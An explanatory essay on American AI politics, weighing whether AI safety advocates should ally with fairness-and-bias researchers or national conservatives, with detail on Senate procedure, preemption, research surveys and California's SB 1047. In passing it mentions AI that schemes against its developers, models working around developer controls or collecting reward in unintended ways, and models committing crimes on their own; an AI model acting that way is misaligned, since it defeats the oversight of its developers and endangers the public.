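# Whom AI safety advocates should ally with in American politics: fairness-and-bias advocates or national conservatives

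## The groups, their aims, and what an alliance would be for

AI safety advocates are people and groups who seek public policy to guard against catastrophic or existential risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning disasters that would kill very many people, end the human species, or permanently take away its control over its future. In the United States there are too few of them to pass laws alone, so they need partners, but they disagree about which. In September 2025, commenters on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety advocates write, argued over two possible allies: the community that works on bias and discrimination in AI systems, and the nationalist and religious wing of the American right. Safety advocates could also ally with both or neither. The commenters disagreed about which group shared more of their positions, which had the power to help, and which would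 keep its commitments.

Part of the trouble is that words like "conservatives" cover several groups that want different things from government.

### Who wants what

Safety advocates worry most about the control problem, the difficulty of getting a very capable AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, spoke for many of them in a March 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) puts the number of signatories at more than 30,000. Some safety advocates ask government for safety tests and public reporting, while others ask for a treaty or an outright halt. The milder demands have led to bills about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Several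 of these bills apply the term to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

A firm that screens job applicants with software comes nowhere near that line, and such firms are a main concern of fairness-and-bias advocates, the researchers and civil rights groups who seek policy against discrimination, surveillance and other present harms of AI. Many people know them as the AI ethics community. They include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her Distributed AI Research Institute, as well as many researchers who attend FAccT, a yearly conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Bristow and colleagues describe, and then dispute, a stereotype in which this community traces the harms of AI to prejudices and inequalities that software copies and enlarges, and distrusts talk of extinction as hype. They do find that the two groups disagree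 about how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety advocates expect that people will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while fairness-and-bias advocates put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. Fairness-and-bias advocates would rather have laws against algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment of people through automated decisions, such as those in hiring or lending. Colorado's legislature passed one in 2024, Senate Bill 24-205.

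National conservatives are the part of the American right that puts nation, religion and family before free markets. They meet at the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon), which the Israeli-American political theorist Yoram Hazony founded in 2019. According to Mother Jones' *JD Vance is auditioning to lead the post-evangelical right* (2026), Vance used the 2024 meeting to try out a version of the speech he then gave at the Republican National Convention. Their best-known voice on AI is probably Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. *The right’s looming war over AI*, an article in the Christian magazine WORLD, reports his warning to the conference that AI "threatens the common man’s liberty" and his attack on transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome the limits of human biology.

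Nicastro (2026), in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, places Hawley in a wider camp of religious and populist "Skeptics". They worry about workers' jobs, children and local communities, and about a tiny elite holding vast power over the country. The Alliance for a Better Future, a policy group, pursues socially conservative aims on AI. Nicastro finds the same worries in two governors closer to the Republican establishment, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. He concedes that the camp's proposals are sometimes vague, especially on jobs. The specific ones include limits on minors' access to chatbots and restrictions on building data centres.

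The tech right wants nearly the opposite. Its investors, executives and officials favour fast AI development and few rules. They include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, and David Sacks, an investor whom President Trump made his adviser on AI. Sacks has repeatedly attacked safety advocates. Leicht notes in *The Devil You Know* that this looks odd, since safety advocates are perhaps the least left-leaning and most pro-technology of the tech right's opponents.

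So the same party includes both the people who most want to restrain AI companies and the people who run or fund them. They quarrel openly. The Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025), a reprinted news report, describes a NatCon speaker berating Sankar to his face. Steve Bannon, the populist broadcaster and former Trump strategist, rejoiced when the president seemed to rein in Elon Musk. But New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism* describes Bannon's populist base as a declining power.

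Neither faction represents Trump's supporters as a whole, more than 77 million of whom voted in 2024. Some of them came to the subject of AI in other ways. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026) profiles Amy Kremer, a former leader of a group in the Tea Party, the anti-tax protest movement of around 2010. She has become one of the more prominent conservative voices in the dispute.

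These distinctions matter because arguments about "the right" often start with one group and end with another. "Conservatives are in power, so ally with them" can be true of Trump's party but false of the national conservatives, if Sacks influences the president on AI and Hawley does not. "They will follow Trump wherever he goes" may describe many of his voters but be a poor description of a movement with a written statement of principles. It is also unclear how much power the national conservatives have. Mother Jones calls them a powerful force in the party, but The Argument's *A tale of two ballrooms* (2025) reports that many of their big speeches in 2025 drew perhaps a couple of hundred people to a room with about 1,000 seats. Neither observation is much help in predicting how a senator would vote on an AI bill.

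AI safety advocates have potential allies beyond the two candidates discussed on LessWrong. Labour unions want to defend jobs, child-safety groups want to protect children from chatbots, and churches have their own reasons to care about human dignity. At least one organisation, the political advocacy group Humans First, already divides up the work of seeking allies and employs a Head of Left Coalition.

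### The votes an ally would have to supply

An ordinary federal bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, a majority in the Senate, and the president's signature. Senators can also filibuster a bill, which means prolonging debate to keep it from reaching a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* describes how the Senate can end debate. Sixteen senators present a motion, the Senate usually votes on it on the second day of session afterwards, and it succeeds with the votes of three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. Opponents can filibuster most bills at least twice, first on the motion to take the bill up and then on the bill itself.

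The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will hold 56 Senate seats from January (Greene 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). An AI bill backed by every Democrat would still need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. The New Republic's opinion piece *Why I’m Nervous as Hell* predicts that those four votes will almost never appear, because the Republican who supplies the sixtieth vote invites a well-financed challenger at the next primary. That warning is sensible for the piece's own examples, such as health insurance subsidies and the minimum wage, which are Democratic causes, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because some Republicans want AI restrictions themselves.

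Democrats could change the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, though Greene finds their senators split over whether to do it. Trump could still veto their bills, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era* (2026), the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, admits that Trump will not sign everything they pass.

Budget bills can avoid the filibuster through a procedure called reconciliation. It limits Senate debate to 20 hours, so nobody needs 60 votes to end debate and a simple majority can pass the bill. The Byrd rule restricts what the bill can contain, using six tests to identify provisions that don't belong in a budget. If a senator objects to a provision and the objection is upheld, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill survives. A safety standard for AI models would probably fail these tests, since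 it has little to do with taxing or spending. Opponents of AI rules tried reconciliation anyway. The law firm Pillsbury traces the moratorium, a 2025 proposal to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, to that year's House reconciliation bill.

The moratorium was an attempt at preemption, in which a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same matter. A milder form, floor preemption, overrides only weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in force. Preemption could override many laws, since legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills within two years and 38 states enacted laws, according to the Platte Institute's *Research Note*.

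A president can also act alone, within limits. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence*. Farmer explains in *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* that such an order relies on the president's authority to direct federal agencies, and expects the disputes to go through the courts case by case. The agencies can sue states, for instance by arguing that a state AI law unconstitutionally regulates commerce between states. The CHRO Association's *Trump Issues Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, a briefing for personnel executives, calls this "an uncertain legal argument at best". The Platte Institute adds that judges have tended to doubt that a president can override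 state law without Congress.

That sends preemption back to Congress, where the CHRO Association thinks 60 votes for it will be hard to get. The filibuster protects state AI laws from Congress, but it also keeps Congress from passing strong ones of its own. Because 41 senators can block a bill that needs 60 votes, safety advocates can defend state laws with a much smaller coalition than they would need to pass a federal safety law.

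### Campaigns, alliances and the price of each

How much safety advocates need to know about a partner depends on what they want to do together. In a single-issue campaign, groups cooperate on one decision and promise nothing beyond it. The 2025 campaign against the moratorium, for example, included groups that agreed on little else. In a standing alliance, partners expect to work together on many decisions and support each other's aims. Free-market and religious conservatives in America had such an alliance for decades during the Cold War, known as "fusionism", and each backed much of the other's programme.

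National conservatives have considered this difference too. The Argument reports that Rachel Bovard, a vice president at the Conservative Partnership Institute, told the 2025 conference that "Short-term alliances are necessary" when discussing the tech right, but warned against naively entering another fusionism. Hazony defended working with people he dislikes by arguing that nobody wins elections without a coalition. Safety advocates who approach this movement should expect its members to see them as short-term allies too.

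Safety advocates have to judge any potential ally by which positions it shares with them, whether its support would change outcomes, whether it would stay in the alliance, and what they would lose by allying with it.

Safety advocates can easily overcount the positions they share with either group. Bristow and colleagues find that safety and fairness researchers both think technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously, and that they support many of the same policy proposals. National conservatives distrust the companies too. But groups that distrust the same companies can still want different laws, and neither an audit of hiring software nor an age limit for chatbots slows the training of a dangerous model. The number of shared positions also depends on the safety advocate's goal. Someone who wants only a halt to the most advanced AI can work with anybody who wants that halt,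 for whatever reason, while someone who hopes for a treaty with China needs partners who will accept treaties.

The most useful ally is a pivotal one, whose support changes the result of a vote, and which ally is pivotal can differ from one bill to the next. In the Senate of 2027, the additional votes an ordinary bill needs must come from Republicans, which favours allies whom Republican senators listen to. In California, where Democrats have large legislative majorities, a conservative endorsement changes much less, and a civil rights group that can persuade wavering Democrats may matter more.

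Whether an ally stays depends partly on how easily someone else can give it what it wants. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) quotes the December 2025 order's call for a federal law that overrides conflicting state laws while making sure that "children are protected". A conservative whose main worry is chatbots and children might accept that deal, leaving safety advocates with nothing. A bill with strong rules against discrimination and none on catastrophic risk could tempt fairness-and-bias advocates in the same way.

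An alliance can weaken the safety agenda. Safety advocates have long feared that everyday concerns would push extinction risk out of legislation altogether, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Alex McCoy, who holds the left-coalition post at Humans First, answers that people who feel the present harms first may still believe in Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Safety advocates who ally with one political side can also lose their standing with the other. In the discussion of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 post, one contributor wanted to keep AI safety from becoming partisan, as climate change has. Another replied that avoiding the left had already done harm, because it made safety-minded people less wary of commercial motives and so readier to join the companies racing to build the technology.

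## Up to 2024: safety and fairness researchers divide, and the case for joining them

Researchers disagreed over whether to focus on present or future AI long before either side had much influence on legislation. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces concern about the far future of AI to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who in 1965 predicted an "intelligence explosion" in which machines would improve themselves and far surpass human intelligence. When the early predictions failed, most AI researchers turned to systems that did one job, and some came to see talk of human-level machines as a threat to their respectability. Both the concern and the opposition to it revived with *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2016 New York Times article that Baum quotes, the Microsoft researcher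 Kate Crawford called worry about superintelligence a distraction from the sexism and racism already present in machine-learning software.

### Two research communities

The people who shared Bostrom's worry built a field largely outside universities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, turned such fears into engineering problems, such as how to keep a system from collecting its reward in ways its designers never intended. Many of the field's members and much of its money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. That money came chiefly from Open Philanthropy, which gives away the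 fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Fairness-and-bias research began with software that was already in use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites a study of face-analysis programs whose errors varied by race and sex, and another of a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Researchers in this field drew on critical theory and the social study of science, as Bristow and colleagues describe, and they had their own conference, FAccT. Their funders were also mostly different from those of safety researchers. When Gebru founded her institute in 2021, the Ford and MacArthur foundations helped fund it.

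The two communities also differ in moral outlook. Bristow and colleagues associate safety researchers with mainly utilitarian values, which call for protecting the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, while fairness researchers give more weight to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Baum notes that both outlooks can start from the idea that all lives count equally. Someone who applies this idea to people alive today will object when courts use software that leads to harsher sentences for Black defendants, but extending it to every future generation may lead to the conclusion that such a case matters little beside a risk to all of them, which was unlikely to please researchers who had spent years on such cases.

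Their politics also differ, though less clearly. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, observe that the labour, racial and environmental harms that fairness advocates stress also concern the contemporary left. Many safety advocates are closer to technology-minded libertarians or to Washington's national security hawks.

### Four proposals to join them

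Baum thought the quarrel was a waste of effort. Baum (2016) had already suggested that some actions would address both near-term and long-term AI, so nobody needed to choose. His 2018 paper divides the factions differently, into "societalists", who develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its scientific interest. This puts those who worry about discrimination and those who worry about superintelligence on the same side.

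Baum gives this new faction three joint tasks: change the profession's norms so that more AI researchers care about the consequences of their work, do technical research that makes any AI more beneficial, and support policies that cover both near-term and long-term AI. He expects that emphasizing near-term AI will often help, because researchers and politicians are more interested in it.

The opponents in Baum's scheme are scientists who don't think about society. That description probably fit 2018 better than 2024, when opposition to AI rules came mainly from companies and investors with strong views about society. Baum also accepts that societalists will keep disagreeing about which effects of AI to work on, and leaves them to settle it by ordinary political bargaining, which is most of the work in a legislature.

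Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that people are wrong to see the two sets of issues as disconnected, and that researchers on one have good reasons to take the other seriously. Roytburg and Miller later gave an example of a connection. Fairness researchers want automated decisions to make sense to the people they affect, and safety researchers want to inspect the inner mechanisms of models, so both have to deal with systems whose workings are hard to see. Such connections are a good reason for the two groups to read each other's papers, but a weaker reason for them to lobby together, since people can use the same technique for different ends.

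Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because they bundle together four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme. A researcher who studies whether today's facial recognition could entrench a dictatorship for fifty years is near-term on the first question and long-term on the second. Researchers who state their priorities on each question separately can find collaborators whom the labels had hidden. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, which summarised the paper, agreed that the divide made it harder for each community to spot relevant work by the other. But clearer language resolves only the disagreements that unclear language caused. A fairness researcher who puts the chance of uncontrollable AI near zero will still put it there after answering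 all four questions.

The fourth proposal is the most useful for politics because it doesn't require anyone to change their mind. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical decision without agreeing on the principles behind it, as judges do when they reach the same verdict for different reasons. Two groups could back the same AI policy even though each thinks the other's reason for it is wrong, and they could postpone the argument over reasons indefinitely. This is very close to what the previous section called a single-issue campaign.

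Stix and Maas call such an agreement a "stopgap", best suited to cases where action is urgent and deeper agreement is far off, and they admit that somebody could reject it by denying the urgency. They also warn that groups that agree only that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" may not have agreed on any policy. Such a pact would be a conflationary alliance, which is held together by a vague word or slogan that its members understand differently. Unlike the partners in an incompletely theorized agreement, who want the same law for different reasons, these members may want different laws and not find out until somebody drafts one.

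### Mandatory audits as an example

Safety and fairness concerns can overlap closely, as they do on audits. Both communities have called for independent auditors to examine AI companies, according to Arnold and Toner, who complain that companies are now "grading their own homework". They suggest that the federal government buy certain AI systems only if an outside auditor has certified them. They also want a public body to supervise the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the firms that audit companies' accounts.

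Suppose Congress made audits compulsory. A fairness advocate could support the bill because auditors would check whether hiring software rejects qualified Black applicants more often than white ones. A safety advocate could support it because auditors would check whether a new model helps people make biological weapons or works around its developer's controls. Neither has to believe in the other's danger, but both need auditors whom the company can't fire for reporting bad news, who have access to the system and its records, and whose findings have consequences. Companies would fight these parts of the bill hardest, so a second group of supporters is worth having.

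The first difficulty is deciding which systems the auditors examine. A bill that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would exempt most hiring software, which the fairness advocate wants audited. If the bill instead covers only systems that make decisions about jobs, loans and housing, a laboratory could train a dangerous model without being audited. The two fields also collect different kinds of evidence. In their survey of conference papers, Silva and Oduro found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated measurements, compared with 69 percent of ethics papers. About 5 percent of ethics papers drew on audits, but only 0.4 percent of safety papers did. An auditor trained in one field would not automatically know what researchers in the other want to find out.

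Congress also could not solve the problem by telling auditors to check whether companies keep their own promises. Frontier developers publish frameworks that list which capabilities would trigger added safeguards. Silva and Oduro find that these triggers mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that few frameworks include one for discrimination. They cite the chip maker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere as exceptions.

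A bill that served both groups would therefore need a common institution with two lists of systems and tests. Such a bill is possible, but it would be longer and have more opponents than a bill with one list, and a legislator can always offer to drop one of the lists during negotiations. The partners would do well to decide beforehand whether either will accept a bill with only its own list.

### The break of 2023

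The Future of Life Institute's pause letter could have been an occasion for this kind of agreement. Besides the six-month halt, the signatories asked for auditing and certification, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to identify synthetic media. They even cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, over which Gebru had lost her job at Google.

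Its authors replied angrily within days. They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarks, but objected that the letter ignored harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose how they build their systems and answer for the results. Bristow and colleagues record the same complaint from other researchers, who thought the letter gave speculative risks far too much attention. The two sides shared several demands but fell out, mostly over which danger deserved the most attention.

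The quarrel spread as the risk of human extinction from AI became a respectable topic. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. An editorial in the journal *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, soon told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In November, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

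Each side had grievances that went beyond policy. Some fairness researchers argued that safety research descends from eugenics, and blamed a bundle of ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that they called TESCREAL. Bristow and colleagues also report complaints that safety advocates recruited students for the companies causing harm and treated discrimination as a "pet issue". Safety researchers answered that their critics used insults, such as "spicy autocorrect" for large language models, instead of arguments. They thought that working only on present harms might be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

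Prominent safety advocates sometimes confirmed the critics' picture of them. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that once everybody is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro quote this alongside a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, that digital intelligence taking over is a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Even if Hinton is right about the stakes, such remarks don't win allies.

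### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Crawford's 2016 charge had now become the main argument against safety advocates. It covers several claims that need different evidence, since the scarce resource might be the public's concern, researchers' time, donors' money or regulators' attention.

Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break down the argument that talk about existential risk distracts from present harms. In their version, such talk raises hype and investment, makes technology executives more prominent in policy, and lets companies steer discussion towards the future. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk about existential risk causes it, and whether it then draws attention from present harms. The argument holds only if the answer to all three questions is yes. They find it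 most plausible for executives who resist regulation while recommending that companies regulate themselves, since this certainly could distract from present harms. They are more sceptical about companies' framing of the discussion, because recent corporate communications show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage the company's brand.

The claim about public concern is the best tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines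 in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms mostly didn't fall, which counts against the distraction charge. In the first experiment, these readers also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but that result just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the effect was small, positive and indistinguishable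 from zero. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

This is decent evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but it shows less than some safety advocates have claimed. Participants saw five headlines once, whereas critics object to years of coverage. They also rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, while legislators with limited committee time have to choose. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, took the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age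 of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals that doesn't settle whether long-term risks draw funding, expertise and regulatory attention away from present ones.

Silva and Oduro, who are critics of the safety field, have produced some figures on how researchers divide their time. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total to 6.4 percent and overtook ethics papers in 2025. The share of ethics papers stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent while the conferences grew, so their yearly number rose from 318 to 1,213. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, their share fell to 4.2 percent, which gives some support to the charge that safety work displaces ethics work. Nobody can tell from these counts how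 many ethics papers researchers would have written if safety had never become fashionable.

Silva and Oduro have a different complaint, and their data support it better. Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, against 78 percent of ethics papers, and the safety share hardly changed as the field grew. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. The gap is partly a matter of definition, since they instructed the models to count most work on social bias as ethics. They tried to get around this by also recording the vocabulary of every abstract on racial harm, whatever its category, and found safety terms in 3 of 254. A fairness advocate might reasonably conclude that safety researchers don't share her concerns, even if they have taken nothing from her.

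The same survey found only 28 papers in six years on controlling AI systems, AI that schemes against its developers, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined. More of this work probably appears in company reports and preprints, which the survey leaves out. Still, most safety work at the conferences is about how models function, how to attack them and how to train them to behave, and much of that has little to do with extinction.

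Researchers have directly tested the distraction charge on public concern, and the evidence goes against it. The evidence on research supports the charge only weakly. No one has tested it on money or regulators' attention, which an advocacy group in Washington would mind losing most.

### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller measured the divide by looking at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard false matches. That left 6,442 papers. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched keywords from only one list, and as mixed if it matched both. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers, linking any two who had worked together.

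In that network, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within a community. Roytburg and Miller compared it with versions whose labels they had shuffled at random, and found more separation than chance would produce. Chains of at most five collaborations linked 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent in the shuffled networks.

The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the two communities, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact depends on a handful of brokers. (Their abstract attributes a similar figure to 5 percent of papers, but the results table counts authors.) The shuffled networks make this conclusion much weaker, because the top 5 percent there lay on 86.4 percent of the paths. Most of the concentration would exist whatever the authors worked on, since a few prolific people connect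 almost any scientific field.

The labels given to individual authors also make the gap look less absolute. Among authors with two or more papers, 51 percent counted as mixed rather than purely safety or purely ethics. The mixed category is loose, since one stray keyword can put an author in it, but its size is hard to reconcile with two entirely separate camps.

Roytburg and Miller infer that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Co-authorship alone can't establish that, since heart surgeons and dentists also rarely write papers together, and not because of any hostility. The study is also about academics, while the partners in a political alliance would mostly be lobbyists, lawyers and civil rights organisations, who don't publish at these conferences. It does suggest that few people on either side have friends on the other who could vouch for them. Such friends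 matter when a campaign has only an afternoon to decide whether to accept an amendment.

### The case for an alliance

Arnold and Toner make the political case for an alliance, which is that safety and fairness advocates share an opponent in industry lobbyists. By August 2024, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, but most had stalled. Schumer's forums on AI had produced a document with few concrete recommendations beyond more investment, and the lobbyists had recovered from their surprise at ChatGPT's success. Arnold and Toner argue that safety and fairness advocates were helping the lobbyists by attacking each other. The lobbyists did not distinguish between the two groups, and a venture capitalist's manifesto popular in Silicon Valley listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together under the heading "The Enemy".

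Apart from audits, they recommend money and staff for the agencies that would regulate AI, better methods of measuring what AI systems can do, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure of training data and test results, and clear rules about who pays when AI causes damage. The list is sensible, and each item offers something to both groups. Much of it would help the government see what companies are doing without yet restricting them. Disclosure and liability go further, and Arnold and Toner expect serious opposition to incident tracking as well. The list would do little to bring about the halt that some safety advocates think is necessary.

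In 2023, some safety advocates offered a different argument for a broader alliance. They reasoned that the same few companies are responsible whatever one expects AI to do, because those companies build powerful systems without anyone's consent. The companies are profiting from hype at the expense of the poor if AI is a stupid machine that people trust too much, and gambling with everybody's life if it is close to superintelligence. In both cases, they argued, the remedy is to curb the companies' power and slow them down, so the scientific disagreement stops mattering for politics. They cited as precedents the campaigns against genetically modified crops and solar geoengineering, in which small coalitions delayed a technology.

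But the scientific disagreement still matters. Someone who thinks AI is merely overrated has good reason to regulate its use in courts and hospitals but much less reason to stop research, since on that view the harms are smaller and the benefits might outweigh them. Supporters of an alliance reply that fairness advocates have often been more hostile to AI companies than safety advocates, many of whom work for those companies. That is true of some prominent fairness advocates, and it is a reason to campaign with them now, but they might not support a halt to research if companies began to treat workers and minorities better.

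Public opinion offers another reason to seek allies, though a weaker reason to choose fairness advocates in particular. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built on extinction have failed to mobilise people. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents, and concern rose when the messages dealt with harms closer to home, namely lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. This seems to recommend allies who know about such harms. Fairness advocates have no special claim to these subjects, since unions, parents' groups and religious conservatives all talk about them.

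### The case against

The usual objection to an alliance is that the most prominent fairness advocates don't want one. Those who think the AI safety movement descends from eugenics are unlikely to join a coalition with it. In 2026, after years of attempts at reconciliation, Silva and Oduro concluded that AI safety "does not intend to save us all from catastrophic harm". Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that some people reject any attempt to build bridges. They believe these people are a minority, but they cite no survey that shows this.

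Their better answer is a list of things people from various backgrounds have done together, including open letters asking the European Union to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act, calling for restrictions on sexual deepfakes, and seeking legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. None of these required Gebru's approval. An advocate looking for partners can ignore the harshest critics and approach the many researchers and organisations who have never posted an insult. The critics could still do damage by attacking colleagues who cooperate, and the size of that risk is hard to judge from outside.

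Safety advocates' own behaviour may also explain some of the hostility. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to do things that increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise large sums, place people in government and favour people who share their worries when giving out jobs and grants. Outsiders can't inspect motives, so they react to the accumulation of power itself, and Ngo counts criticism from fairness advocates among these reactions. He recommends work that looks legitimate to outsiders, such as informing the public and preventing any group from gaining too much control over AI.

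If Ngo is right, safety advocates could reduce the hostility with moderate concessions. According to Bristow and colleagues, some fairness researchers want safety advocates to acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Such talk makes products sound powerful and attracts investors and recruits. Safety advocates can admit this without giving up anything they believe, and it would be a smaller concession than sharing money or adding provisions against discrimination to their bills.

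The more serious objection is that an alliance could make AI safety partisan. Americans associate work on bias with the left, so Republicans might come to oppose safety rules out of party loyalty. This can happen quickly. People treated gun control largely as a question of crime prevention until the National Rifle Association changed course at its 1977 convention and made it a matter of rights and identity. Protecting the ozone layer stayed largely nonpartisan, partly because the evidence was clear and industry helped design the solution.

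Safety advocates who reason this way recommend a neutral relationship with the fairness community. They would not act as part of the same movement, but they would avoid opposing it or competing with it for attention. This approach is attractive because it avoids the insults of 2023 without taking on a partner's enemies. It leaves room for an incompletely theorized agreement on something like audits, provided each group campaigns under its own name. It rules out a standing alliance, which would require safety advocates to defend laws against algorithmic discrimination when those came under attack.

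Neutrality is worth its drawbacks only if AI safety can stay out of party politics. A reader who later reviewed Ngo's post doubted that it can. He argued that American voters have sorted themselves into parties so thoroughly that any subject becomes polarised once enough people care about it, unless the country changes its voting system. On that view, safety advocates who keep their distance from the left delay polarisation by a few years at most, and lack allies in the meantime. His argument is about electoral systems and includes no data on AI, and the ozone case suggests that exceptions exist. But advocates do face the dilemma he describes, because they need public attention to pass a law, and that attention draws in the parties.

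A left-wing reputation would hurt safety advocates most in the U.S. Senate, where they need Republican votes. In a state legislature that Democrats control, the larger danger is that fairness advocates don't support a safety bill, or ask legislators to spend their limited time on a different one.

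## 2024: the California and Colorado bills and who supported them

Legislators in two states passed major AI bills in 2024, each addressing the concerns of a different camp. California's Senate Bill 1047 dealt with catastrophes that a frontier model might cause. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 dealt with discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) drew the same contrast that September and added that no other state measure had caused as much controversy as California's. The two campaigns provide early evidence of whether safety and fairness-and-bias advocates help each other pass bills.

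### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He said he wanted to write into law the safety testing that companies had already promised President Biden and foreign leaders, according to CalMatters (2024).

The version of the bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered in April required developers to decide, before training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities. Developers who could vouch for a model under penalty of perjury would be exempt from most of the other duties. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) objected to a later draft of this exemption because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed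 it, so every developer above the threshold had to take the same precautions.

By then the bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing power. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes the model committed on its own; or something comparably grave. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an outside auditor. The state's attorney general could seek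 a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

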